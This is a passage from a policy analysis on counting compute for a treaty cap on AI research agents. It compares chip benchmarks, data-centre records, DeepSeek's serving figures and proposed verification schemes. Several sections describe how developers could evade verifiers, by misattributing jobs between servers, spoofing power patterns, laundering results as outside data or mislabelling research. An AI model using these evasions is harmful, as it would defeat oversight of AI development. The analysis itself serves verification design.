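Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public code repositories. Sessions run for up to 200 turns, and requests average about 27,000 input tokens. The test adds agents until the system can no longer give them the required speed. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the required speeds are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, and three-quarters of requests must reach the target. The test also limits the wait for the first token to 3 to 10 seconds.

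Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's figures from the first round. A GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 supported 1.4, a ratio of 41. At those rates, an eight-GPU H200 server could run 11 agents and a full GB300 rack more than 4,000. The ratio per megawatt was lower, at 24 (61,400 agents against 2,600), because each GB300 draws more power. A declaration counts chip-hours, so it needs the ratio per chip, but vendors mostly advertise the ratio per megawatt.

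The measured ratio is well above Epoch AI's 25, even though the H200 is a better inference chip than the H100. One reason may be that Nvidia itself tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 without Nvidia's help. Artificial Analysis cautions that the H200 may therefore have more room for improvement. With equal effort on both chips, the ratio would probably be lower than 41.

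SemiAnalysis runs a rival benchmark called InferenceX, which tests chips continuously. The version described in February in *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) already covered Nvidia's range from the H100 to the GB300. In August, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) added a workload drawn from real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, with contexts of up to a million tokens. In these sessions the server can reuse stored context for over 95% of the input, so the chip has little new text to read in prefill even though the inputs are long.

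The GB200 and GB300 count as equal by 8-bit rate but differ by 50% in TPP. In AgentX, SemiAnalysis tested both on the 744-billion-parameter model GLM 5.3 at 135 tokens a second per user. The GB200 produced 14,234 tokens a second per chip and the GB300 produced 16,586, which is 17% more.

For Google's TPU v7, the published results are per dollar. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, report AgentX results on four models:

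- On GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, the TPU delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X, at speeds from 60 to 300 tokens a second per user. Nvidia's chips were still cheaper when they ran the model at 4 bits, with some loss of quality.
- On Qwen3.5, the TPU at 8 bits beat the GB300 at 8 bits at every speed and roughly matched it at 4 bits.
- On Kimi K3, it was competitive with the GB300 and delivered 1.15 to 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X. Inferact, a company that develops the open-source serving program vLLM, submitted this result.
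- On Meta's Muse Spark Open, it was competitive per dollar, though Meta had designed the model with GPUs in mind. RadixArk, which makes the serving program SGLang, submitted this one.

These results are good evidence that the TPU v7 belongs in the same class as Nvidia's recent chips, as its datasheet suggests, but they don't include a conversion ratio. To get one, a regulator would have to multiply tokens per dollar by the price of a chip-hour. Google presumably pays less for its own chips than outside customers do, so two developers with identical TPUs could get different ratios.

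Amazon's newest chip, Trainium3, was 4% ahead of Nvidia's GB300 on the AgentX benchmark when running GLM-5.2 and 5.3 at 4 bits, although the GB300 produced its first token sooner (EconoTimes, *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark*, 2026).

The industry consortium MLCommons runs a third test, MLPerf Endpoints, in which companies submit results for their own systems. Nvidia (2026) compared its Rubin and GB300 chips on Kimi K3, with an average speed of at least 50 tokens a second per user. The raw figures allow a calculation per chip:

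Rubin: 41,414 tokens a second ÷ 32 chips = 1,294

GB300: 2,210 tokens a second ÷ 48 chips = 46

The per-chip ratio of Rubin to GB300 is 28, compared with 3.5 by 8-bit rate. Nvidia advertised "over 10x" because it divided by electrical power, and the Rubin system had about 2.5 times as much power per chip. The 28 is probably too high, because the GB300 system was serving only one request per chip, at 56 tokens a second, and could likely have served more before its speed fell to 50. Rubin's result is provisional until MLCommons verifies it.

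The table sets the results per chip beside the ratios of 8-bit peak rates:

| Chips compared | Test and model | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Who set up the systems | Ratio by 8-bit rate | Ratio on agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 and H100 | Epoch AI's index | modelled | nobody (calculation) | 2.5 | 25 |
| GB300 rack and B300 server | Epoch AI's index | modelled | nobody (calculation) | 1.0 | 1.9 |
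| GB300 and H200 | AA-AgentPerf, DeepSeek V4 Pro | at least 20 | Nvidia (GB300), Artificial Analysis (H200) | 2.5 | 41 |
| GB300 and GB200 | AgentX, GLM 5.3 | 135 | SemiAnalysis | 1.0 | 1.17 |
| Rubin and GB300 | MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3 | at least 50 | Nvidia | 3.5 | 28 |

Datasheet figures work fairly well for comparing two chips of the same generation in the same kind of rack. They fail when the generation or the size of the group of linked chips changes, and they always understate the relative performance of the newer or better-connected system.

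### Speed, context and model size

Whoever sets up a benchmark has to choose a speed, and the choice can matter as much as the chip. On GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis measured the GB300 at three speeds:

| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Tokens per second per chip | Users served at once |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 15,727 | about 56 |
| 213 | 10,166 | about 23 |
| 274 | 3,637 | about 3 |

Users got tokens 80% faster in the last row than in the first, but the GB300's throughput fell by 77%. If another chip's throughput stayed constant over that range, its throughput ratio to the GB300 would change more than fourfold.

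SemiAnalysis lists the B300 at 19,984 tokens a second per chip on the same model, which is more than any of the GB300's figures, but the B300 was running at only 93 tokens a second per user. Without the speeds per user, a reader could rank the two systems in the wrong order and conclude that chips work better in groups of eight, as in the B300 system, than in groups of 72, as in the GB300 system.

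The ranking may change altogether at very high speeds. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, GPUs do best when serving many users at low or medium speed, which is why OpenAI and others are evaluating Cerebras and Groq systems for uses that need very fast responses. Research agents don't have a customer waiting, so a developer could run them slowly to get more total work from each chip, or quickly to finish a chain of experiments sooner. The regulator would have to guess which speed is typical.

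Benchmarks also differ in which tokens they count. In the first row of the SemiAnalysis figures, 56 users receiving 152 tokens a second each get about 8,500 tokens a second in total, which is less than the throughput of a single chip. The throughput must therefore include input tokens, most of which the system takes from stored context. The MLPerf figures count only output tokens. A rule that set a number of "tokens per chip-hour" without specifying whether input tokens count would be off by an order of magnitude or more.

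Context length mainly changes how many agents a chip can serve. In the MLPerf workload, Nvidia found that the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at an agent's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th. If each agent had a context of 200,000 tokens, the H100 in the earlier calculation could serve only 3 agents at 50 tokens a second instead of 27, and the GB300 could serve 13 instead of 96. The ratio of the GB300's capacity to the H100's would rise only from 3.6 to 4.3. However, some chips have features that help with long contexts. The GB300 processes attention faster than the GB200, and Converge Digest reports that this makes it up to 1.5 times cheaper per token when the input is 128,000 tokens long. But in AgentX at 135 tokens a second, the GB200 was cheaper.

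Model size has a stronger effect, because a large model can take up most of a small system's memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take about 0.8 TB at 4 bits. Eight H200s, with 141 GB each, have 1.13 TB in total, which leaves about 41 GB per GPU for stored context. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 TB and would have 277 GB per GPU left. A GB300 has twice the memory of an H200, but in this arrangement nearly seven times as much room for agents' stored context.

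Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes about 1.5 TB in its 4-bit format, so it doesn't fit on eight H200s. A developer would have to split it between two servers, whose connection is much slower than the links inside a rack. On AgentX, Nvidia puts the GB300's advantage over the H200 per megawatt at up to 15 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro and roughly 80 times for Kimi K3. The advantage would presumably be far smaller for a model that fits on one chip.

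Nvidia's other comparisons with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, fall between those two. Nvidia reported up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt in AA-AgentPerf, and IT-Online reports Nvidia's claim of up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt in the February version of InferenceX. All four figures may well be accurate, and together they show that the ratio between the same two generations can vary more than fivefold with the workload.

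Even equipment that contains no accelerator can change the result. WEKA and Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on one B300 server for eight hours. Nexithon Technologies reports that the server produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per GPU-hour when the companies added shared flash storage for the agents' contexts. Without the storage, 60% of the prefill work went into recomputing context that the server had processed earlier in the session. A conversion ratio for "a B300" would have to assume that such storage is either present or absent.

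### Software updates after the cap

Software is the hardest of these factors to deal with because it keeps changing after a chip enters service. Artificial Analysis saw the software configurations for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after the model's release. In MLPerf, updates to Nvidia's serving program made the same Blackwell GPUs up to 2.7 times faster, according to an Nvidia article that daily.dev republished. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training*, reports a fourfold gain in the GB200's performance per watt from software.

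Software improvements also arrive at different times for different chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes an AI system that optimised the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for Nvidia's B200. Peak throughput rose to three times that of vLLM, and the B200 beat every comparable published result for the GB300. A table of ratios compiled that week would have ranked the older chip above the newer one. The same optimisations might well work on the GB300, but until someone applied them, the benchmark would partly reflect which chip programmers had spent more time on.

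Suppose a treaty sets a cap of 1 million H100e-hours a week and counts a GB300 as 25 H100e. A developer can then use 40,000 GB300-hours for its agents. What happens next depends on which chip gets better software:

| Change after the agreement | Updated ratio | What 40,000 GB300-hours count as | GB300-hours allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 1.0 million | 40,000 |
| GB300 becomes 2.7 times faster | 67.5 | 2.7 million | 14,815 |
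| H100 becomes twice as fast | 12.5 | 0.5 million | 80,000 |

In the second row, the developer breaks the cap without buying a chip or running an extra job. Counting this as a breach might be right if the developer uses the new software, since it then gets 2.7 times as much agent work. But large developers write their own serving software, which may have had the same optimisation months earlier or may never benefit from it.

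The third row makes little sense, because the developer's allowance doubles when somebody improves a chip that the developer may not own. A regulator could avoid this by measuring the H100 once and keeping its score fixed, but the problem in the second row would remain. Leaving the ratio at 25 would solve that problem, but the cap would then loosen as software improves.

A benchmark can speed up these changes. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 improvements to open-source serving software that developers made using AgentX as a guide. They consider these improvements the benchmark's most valuable result so far and say that most of them carry over to real traffic. This is good for chip buyers, but for a regulator it means that measuring agent work in public may help everyone do more of it.

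### A benchmark unit or a datasheet unit

A benchmark-based unit has the advantage of measuring the work the cap is meant to limit. An 8-bit ratio may understate a GB300's capacity to run agents about tenfold. Even a poor benchmark would probably come closer. If the right ratio for a developer's agents were 25, a table that listed 12 or 50 would be off by about a factor of two. A benchmark also captures the combined effect of memory, links between chips and low-precision arithmetic, so nobody has to decide how to weight them.

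The datasheet's error favours developers that own GB300 racks over those that still use H100s, and it gives any developer with both a strong reason to run its research on the racks. The size of the error would matter less if it were the same for everyone, because the regulator could then set a lower cap.

However, a datasheet ratio is easy to check and doesn't depend on who tuned the software. Disputes over a benchmark would be much harder to settle. Shan and colleagues recount that when a TPU beat the GB300 on Qwen3.5, Nvidia assigned a team to work nights and weekends on a better submission. The team's first attempt was still 1.64 times worse per dollar across most of the range. A treaty body would face similar contests over every ratio, between governments as well as companies.

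A cap would also reverse the incentive to score well. Chip makers want high scores today, but under a cap a high score would mean that each hour on the chip uses up more of the allowance, so developers would prefer chips whose official ratio understates their real performance. Developers that design their own chips, such as Google, would have a reason to submit mediocre configurations and keep their best software private. The regulator would need its own engineers, or an independent laboratory, to measure each chip's real performance.

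Another difficulty is that a benchmark of agents applies only to agents. For large training runs, a GB300 may be worth only two or three H100s. If every GB300-hour counted as 25 H100-hours, training experiments would look about ten times as large as they are. If training and inference had separate ratios, a developer could cut its declared total by 90% by labelling inference as training. These labels would be hard to check for reinforcement learning, which alternates between the two on the same cluster. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that even among agents, the balance between arithmetic, bandwidth and memory size varies substantially with the kind of agent and the design of the model.

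A fixed reference workload could correct some of these faults. The parties would agree on an open-weight model, a set of recorded sessions, a required speed and a minimum accuracy, then test every chip under those conditions. Shared physics computing has long used benchmark units of this kind. Much of the material already exists. *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* provides published session records that keep each request's length, timing and amount of reused context. SemiAnalysis has removed the users' text and code, so a government could run these sessions without seeing anyone's private work.

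*TEAS Bench*, a project of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, already gives its workloads version numbers, so a result always refers to a fixed task. However, the researchers designed it to map trade-offs. "There is no single winner to crown," they write in EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), since the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. A conversion ratio has to reduce these trade-offs to one number.

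The parties can freeze the workload but not the software, because a new chip needs new programs to run at all. They could instead fix the dates of measurement. An independent laboratory would test each chip a few months after launch, using the best software it could find, and publish a ratio that would stand until the next scheduled review. Between reviews, developers would know exactly how much an hour on each chip counts against their cap. At each review, the parties could decide whether to tighten the cap for software progress, which is a political question that an automatic update would hide.

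The workload would also become outdated. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* warns that static benchmarks quickly become obsolete and that participants often submit software built only for the test. Artificial Analysis keeps its full set of sessions secret to prevent such tuning, but a treaty partner would be unlikely to accept a ratio it couldn't reproduce. Old chips would also drop out of the comparison as models grow. For example, SemiAnalysis has no H200 results for GLM 5.3 at the speeds it lists for the GB300. A reference workload would therefore need a newer reference chip, such as the one Epoch AI chose, and the workload itself might need a new version every year or two.

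Declarations can allow for these revisions if they record hours by chip model and by the number of chips linked together, and list inference separately from training. Anyone could then apply a datasheet ratio, this year's benchmark ratio or next year's to the same log, though the official total would have to use one of them. The datasheet ratio is safer when parties that distrust each other may dispute the cap, but for research agents the regulator should expect it to be wrong by several-fold and check it against a benchmark at every review.

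## Records from working data centres: installed, allocated and used compute

A developer can take its hours for each chip model from its data centres' records, but some records count the chips installed, others the chips assigned to jobs, and others the arithmetic those chips complete. These measures of compute can differ more than tenfold on the same day, so an auditor needs a way to check each record against the others.

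### From chips owned to arithmetic done

A chip can be present without doing any work, and it can be hard at work while doing little arithmetic. Five layers separate the two ends, each with its own record:

| Layer | What it counts | Record | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | Chips in the building | Inventory, delivery papers | Owner of the data centre |
| Powered on | Chips connected and ready for work | Power meters, cluster software | Owner of the data centre |
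| Allocated | Chips assigned to a job | Scheduler log, cloud bill | Developer and cloud provider |
| Busy | Chips running any program at that moment | Chip telemetry | Developer |
| Executing | Arithmetic done | Operation counters, or token counts and model size | Developer |

A company can own much more compute than it has running. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5.0 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025 but had only 3.4 million running, because a chip takes roughly one to six months to go from sale to service. A total based on purchases would therefore overstate Google's working capacity by nearly half. Epoch AI estimates that 74% of Meta's chips were running. Any company that is buying quickly will have many chips that are not yet in service.

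Chip telemetry is easy to misread. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports "GPU utilisation", the percentage of a short sampling period in which at least one program was running on the chip. An H100 has 132 processing blocks, but a program that keeps just one of them busy throughout the period produces a reading of 100%. The H100 serving 27 agents in the earlier decode example would also show close to 100%, although it runs at only about 4% of its peak arithmetic rate. Nvidia offers separate counters for the share of time the matrix units are active, which is much closer to the share of peak arithmetic rate achieved.

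*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts that share at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software. An auditor who knows only that a chip was busy can therefore estimate how much arithmetic it did only to within a factor of about a hundred.

Counting operations directly needs a convention too. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some profilers (programs that count a model's operations) treat a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. The datasheet convention counts them as two, so a developer that copied its total from such a profiler would declare half as many operations as under that convention.

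### One day at DeepSeek

In March 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures for one day of serving its V3 and R1 models. Few developers have disclosed enough to get from the number of nodes in use to the amount of arithmetic the chips performed. DeepSeek served the models on nodes of eight Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak 8-bit rate but slower links between chips. Each model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

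Over 24 hours the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Each node averaged about 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens a second in decode.

The input figure needs a correction. For 342 billion of the input tokens, the system had already stored the results from an earlier request that began with the same text, so it could load them instead of computing them again. Only the other 266 billion, or 44%, went through the model. With two operations per active parameter, each token that does go through takes 74 billion operations:

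peak rate of a node: 8 × 1,979 trillion = 15.8 quadrillion operations a second

prefill: 73,700 × 0.44 × 74 billion = 2.4 quadrillion a second, or 15% of peak

decode: 14,800 × 74 billion = 1.1 quadrillion a second, or 7% of peak

Without the correction, prefill would appear to reach 34% of peak. The error would be far larger for coding agents. In SemiAnalysis' AgentX sessions, 95% of input is reused, so counting every input token would overstate the arithmetic in prefill about twentyfold.

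The decode figure is too low because the formula leaves out attention. DeepSeek's average output token had about 5,000 tokens of context. Judging by the model's published design, attention over that much context takes roughly 85 billion operations per token in decode, more than the rest of the model combined. Including them would raise decode from 7% to about 15% of peak. The effect is unusually large here because DeepSeek's design stores context in a compressed form, which reduces memory traffic but requires more arithmetic. Still, two honest developers could declare totals that differ by a factor of two for the same decode work if only one of them counted attention.

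The day's totals, with the short formula, are as follows:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Chips in use at the busiest time | 2,224 |
| Accelerator-hours if all of them had served all day | 53,376 |
| Accelerator-hours allocated to serving | 43,536 |
| 8-bit operations possible in the allocated hours | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Operations executed | 3.2 × 10²² |
| Operations executed, with cached input counted by mistake | 5.7 × 10²² |

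DeepSeek's chips therefore did about 10% of the arithmetic they could have done at peak speed in their allocated hours. DeepSeek had published much of its serving software the same week and presented the figures as an achievement, so this was a well-tuned system.

The difference between the two rows of accelerator-hours matters for a research cap. DeepSeek used up to 278 nodes for serving at peak demand, but an average of 227. It said it moves nodes from serving to research and training at night. If it kept all 278 nodes running, nearly 10,000 accelerator-hours a day went to research. An inspector visiting in the afternoon would have seen those same chips serving customers.

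The figures also allow a check on one another. Dividing the day's tokens by the speed of a node gives the number of nodes that DeepSeek must have used:

prefill: 608 billion ÷ (73,700 × 86,400 seconds) = 95 nodes

decode: 168 billion ÷ (14,800 × 86,400 seconds) = 131 nodes

The sum is within one node of the average DeepSeek stated. This doesn't prove the figures are true, because DeepSeek may have calculated the speeds from the totals. But an auditor could run the same check with token counts from billing records, speeds from a test and node counts from a scheduler, and a developer that falsified one of the three would have to falsify another to match.

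### Operations needed and operations performed

The DeepSeek calculation counts the operations that the model needs, but chips can perform more than that. Engineers therefore use two measures of utilisation. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the needed operations, while hardware FLOP utilisation also counts those that the chip repeats. In training, most of the repetition is recomputation done to save memory.

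Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, calculated as 6*ND*, but the counters on its chips add up to 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both figures could be correct. A forward pass is a third of the 6*ND*, so the hardware total depends on how much of it the developer repeats:

| What the chips recompute | Operations performed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 × 10²⁵ |
| Only the attention step | about 1.03 × 10²⁵ |
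| Every layer once | 1.33 × 10²⁵ |
| Every layer once, and half of them a second time | 1.50 × 10²⁵ |

The second row assumes a model about as wide as Llama 3.1 405B and inputs of about 8,000 tokens. All four runs would produce the same model. A limit of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would permit all four if it applied to the operations needed, but only the first two if it applied to the operations performed.

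An auditor can't tell from the totals alone which explanation is right. If the developer recomputed every layer once, 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations remain unexplained. They might come from a second round of recomputation, work repeated after a crash, or an undeclared experiment. To find out, the auditor would need the training code or the chance to run part of the job again.

For a research cap, the operations needed are probably a better measure than the operations performed, since recomputation adds nothing to the research. If the cap counted operations performed, a developer with plenty of memory would get more research out of the same allowance than one with little. However, outsiders could measure the operations performed more easily.

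### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker and colleagues address this problem with what they call compute accounting. A verifier estimates all the compute a data centre used, works out how much of it the declared jobs account for, and treats a large remainder as a possible violation. The verifier might be a rival government that doesn't trust reports from the chips themselves, so it relies on sensors outside the chips. Baker and colleagues set out three options.

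Under option A, the verifier counts active chip-hours and assumes that the declared jobs ran efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 H100s for a week, which is 168,000 chip-hours, and declares a 16-bit training run of 2.4 × 10²³ operations. At 40% utilisation, the run would take all 168,000 chip-hours. But if the developer secretly reached 50%, it would take only 134,400, leaving 33,600 for something else. The verifier should therefore assume the highest achievable utilisation. An honest developer that reached only 40% would then have 33,600 chip-hours it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a developer become more efficient, perhaps with compensation.

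This option suits large training runs, where utilisation is fairly predictable. Utilisation is harder to predict for research inference, because it changes with how fast agents run, how long their context is and how many share a chip. If a verifier assumed that a decode job could reach 14% of peak and the developer reached 7%, half of the developer's hours would look suspicious.

Option B counts operations instead of chip-hours. The verifier estimates the operations performed from physical measurements, mainly of power, and compares them with the declared operations. A fixed ratio of performed to declared operations allows for recomputation. The safest ratio is one, but that would in effect ban recomputation and make training less efficient. Baker and colleagues consider the option easier to apply to inference, where chips don't normally recompute. However, many systems now speed up decoding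 by drafting tokens and rejecting some of them, so the ratio can exceed one in inference too.

A chip can also do different amounts of work at the same power draw, depending on the job. Baker and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit this. Suppose one server could do 100 operations of job X or 200 of job Y in a given period, and another could do 200 of X or 100 of Y. The developer tells the verifier that each server did the job it is slower at, which accounts for 100 operations of each job. Each server actually did the job it is faster at, so another 100 operations of each job are hidden. The verifier can prevent this by rejecting any set of claims in which swapping the jobs between servers would have got more done.

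Under option C, the verifier counts only the chip-hours whose pattern of power use or data traffic matches a declared job. This catches jobs that use a different method from the one declared. A developer might still compress a job into fewer hours while imitating its normal pattern, and Baker and colleagues think researchers need to test whether such spoofing is practical.

Options A and C start from chip-hours, which are much easier to measure than operations. A meter on each server's power supply, along with cameras and tamper-evident packaging, could be enough to count them. Baker and colleagues call chip-hours "a fairly coarse metric with various physical correlates" and note that the industry already bills by them.

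All three options can reveal a developer's undeclared compute use, but they can't establish that a declared job was research. A developer's own coding agents and its customers' coding agents may run the same model on the same chips with the same power draw. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to know where the requests came from. Customer invoices could help, since a developer that labelled its own agents as customer traffic would have tokens that nobody had paid for.

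The acceptable share of unverified compute is also smaller for a research cap than for a limit on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that data centres keep a registry of what their chips do and show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. An unverified 5% may well be too little for a very large training run. But if research may use 15% of a developer's compute, that 5% is a third of the allowance. The paper also favours limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, which would hamper large training runs but still allow text inference. That limit would not stop research agents, because they work through text inference.

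### A log on the chip

A more ambitious proposal is for the hardware to count operations itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant device between an accelerator and the network. The device would keep a running count of the FLOP the accelerator has performed, using the chip's performance counters, the program code it receives or an approximation from power use.

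The method is designed to catch a developer that lies about the computing jobs it runs. For example, a company might claim to use 80% of a data centre for inference and 20% for training when the whole site is working on one training run. It might also present one large run as several unrelated smaller ones.

To detect this, the devices would trace which computation contributed to which result. Each device has an identifier and starts counting FLOP from zero when the chip powers up. Whenever an accelerator sends data to another, its device attaches its full log, which lists every accelerator that could have influenced the data and how many FLOP each had done. The receiving device adds any new accelerators to its own log and keeps the higher FLOP count for those already listed.

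Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, B would send back a count of 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, A would list 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000. The log for a million accelerators would take only about 30 megabytes.

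A developer could evade the count by finishing one large job, saving the result, and bringing it back later as if it were ordinary training data from outside the system. The log for the new job would then start from zero. Petrie and Aarne offer two remedies. An auditor could inspect samples of the incoming data to confirm that its origin is acceptable, using a digital fingerprint (a hash) to show that the inspected data and the data used are the same. Or the system could accept only data that had existed for a set time. If chips halted at 10²⁶ FLOP and outside data had to be three months old, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by restarting ten times. Small amounts of outside data could enter freely as long as the device recorded their size.

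The remedies suit a training run because its intermediate result is a huge file of model weights, but they suit research agents badly. Agents constantly take in web pages, test results and code, so a three-month delay would stop them working. The valuable result of their research may also be small enough to get past any limit on data size. If a thousand agents spend a month finding a better training method, the developer can write it down in a few pages.

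Tracing can also miss some of the work that a research cap should cover. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the log may leave out computation for messages that an accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts at a chain of reasoning. A regulator could instead add up every device's local count. That total would include failures and count nothing twice, but it would also include customer inference, so the developer would still have to say which chips were doing research.

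If the maker builds the hardware into new chips, Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work for those chips to replace the older ones in frontier AI development. Modifying the network card in existing servers could be quicker, but would need cooperation from the companies that run them.

### What outsiders can reconstruct

Without any such access, outsiders can already estimate a developer's total to within about a factor of two or three. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch AI works from power, spending and hardware sales. It gives each uncertain quantity a range, draws many combinations at random, and reports the median and the middle 90% of the results. For the end of 2025, four of the estimates were:

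| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.8 | Its own figure for electrical power |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 | Google's chips and DeepMind's likely share |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 | Meta's chips and the lab's likely share |

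Estimates become less certain with each step between the evidence and the lab. OpenAI had disclosed its own power capacity. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on a leaked memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and then had to estimate how much of that was Trainium2. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the Anthropic estimate by only 15%.

DeepMind and Meta's lab each get only part of their parent company's compute, and that part is hard to estimate. Google said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but the cloud business also serves DeepMind's models to companies. Epoch AI therefore had to guess DeepMind's share of each half, and its estimate was 46% of Google's total, with a range from 32% to 67%. Meta uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of the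 lab's share "pretty rough". More accurate chip counts would do little to narrow the uncertainty, because the missing information is in the companies' allocation records.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute by dividing its cloud spending by the market price of a chip-hour, and the results give some support to the totals estimated from power. For the end of 2025, this method gave 1.64 million H100e, within 6% of the power-based estimate. For the end of 2024, the two methods gave 506,000 and 384,000 H100e, the higher figure being about a third above the lower.

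The share of compute that goes to research is harder to establish from outside. Epoch AI says that half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, and equates that half to about 900,000 H100e. The H100e figure rests on the assumption that a dollar bought as much compute for research as for serving customers.

### Dollars

Companies already divide their compute spending between research and customers in their accounts, which auditors check. A recent example is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of a planned sale of shares. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of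 the money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

This is roughly what a declaration of research compute would contain, and Anthropic produced it for investors though no AI-specific rule required it. Reporting in dollars puts rented and custom-built chips in the same unit without a table of conversion ratios. The figures also carry more weight than a voluntary disclosure would, because a company that misleads investors in a share-offering document risks lawsuits and penalties.

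Rental prices reflect some of the differences between chips that peak rates miss. In SemiAnalysis' August 2025 survey, which Epoch AI uses, an hour on an H100 cost $1.30, on an H200 $1.60, on a GB200 $3.30 and on a GB300 $3.96. By price, an H200 counts as 1.23 H100s and a GB300 as 3.05, compared with 1.00 and 2.53 by peak 8-bit rate. Customers were apparently paying extra for memory and 4-bit arithmetic, but the GB300's price ratio was far below the 25-fold advantage it has in Epoch AI's later model of agent work.

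But the price of compute depends on who is buying and when. DeepMind uses Google's own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin, so Epoch AI thinks its cost may be under $1 per H100e-hour, less than half the price of renting Nvidia chips in the cloud. If so, a $1 billion cap would allow DeepMind twice as much research as a competitor that rents. Anthropic's bill is hard to convert into chips for the same reason. Spread over the half-year, $8.945 billion would pay for an average of 2.1 million H100e at $1 an hour, but only 1.0 million at $2.

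The price a company pays for compute can also change quickly. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $9.863 billion in the third quarter, more than in the previous two quarters together. Anthropic attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute at higher cost. If that compute cost 50% more per hour than the rest, the quarter's bill would overstate the amount of compute by about 20%. Under a cap in dollars, Anthropic would have had to cut its research because rental prices rose.

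Over longer periods the error is in the opposite direction. Epoch AI notes that the price of renting an H100 for a year fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024, so a fixed budget would have bought around 40% more H100 time for research. A company that owns its chips spreads their cost over several years and can choose, within limits, how many. Once a chip's cost is fully written off, research on it would add little more than the cost of electricity to the declared total.

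Dollars are therefore a poor unit for a cap, but they are useful for checking compliance with one. If a developer declares that research took 10% of its chip-hours but books most of its compute spending as research, it should have to explain the difference.

### Installed, allocated or executed

Installed capacity is the easiest basis for an outsider to verify. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could begin at once by counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to show that none leave. They wouldn't need job records, so the developer would reveal little about its work. But the count includes idle chips as well as busy ones and can't separate research from other uses. For example, DeepSeek's nodes switched from serving to research overnight, which would not have changed the number of chips installed.

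A developer could get around this by keeping its research in a separate building. The cap would then limit the number of chips in that building, and nobody would have to trust a log. Erben and colleagues consider a similar separation for training rules that cover only some techniques, and warn that it may slow communication between the parts of a job. Separate buildings would also waste capacity. Over the day, 18% of the node-hours on the nodes DeepSeek needed at peak were free for other work, and separation would have left them idle. The larger difficulty is that the inspector must still confirm that nobody runs research agents in the other buildings, where most of the chips are.

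Allocated hours are a more direct measure of what the cap limits, because the scheduler records each job and the developer can label it. But the developer writes both the record and the label, so an engineer could shorten a job's hours in the log or label a research job as customer service.

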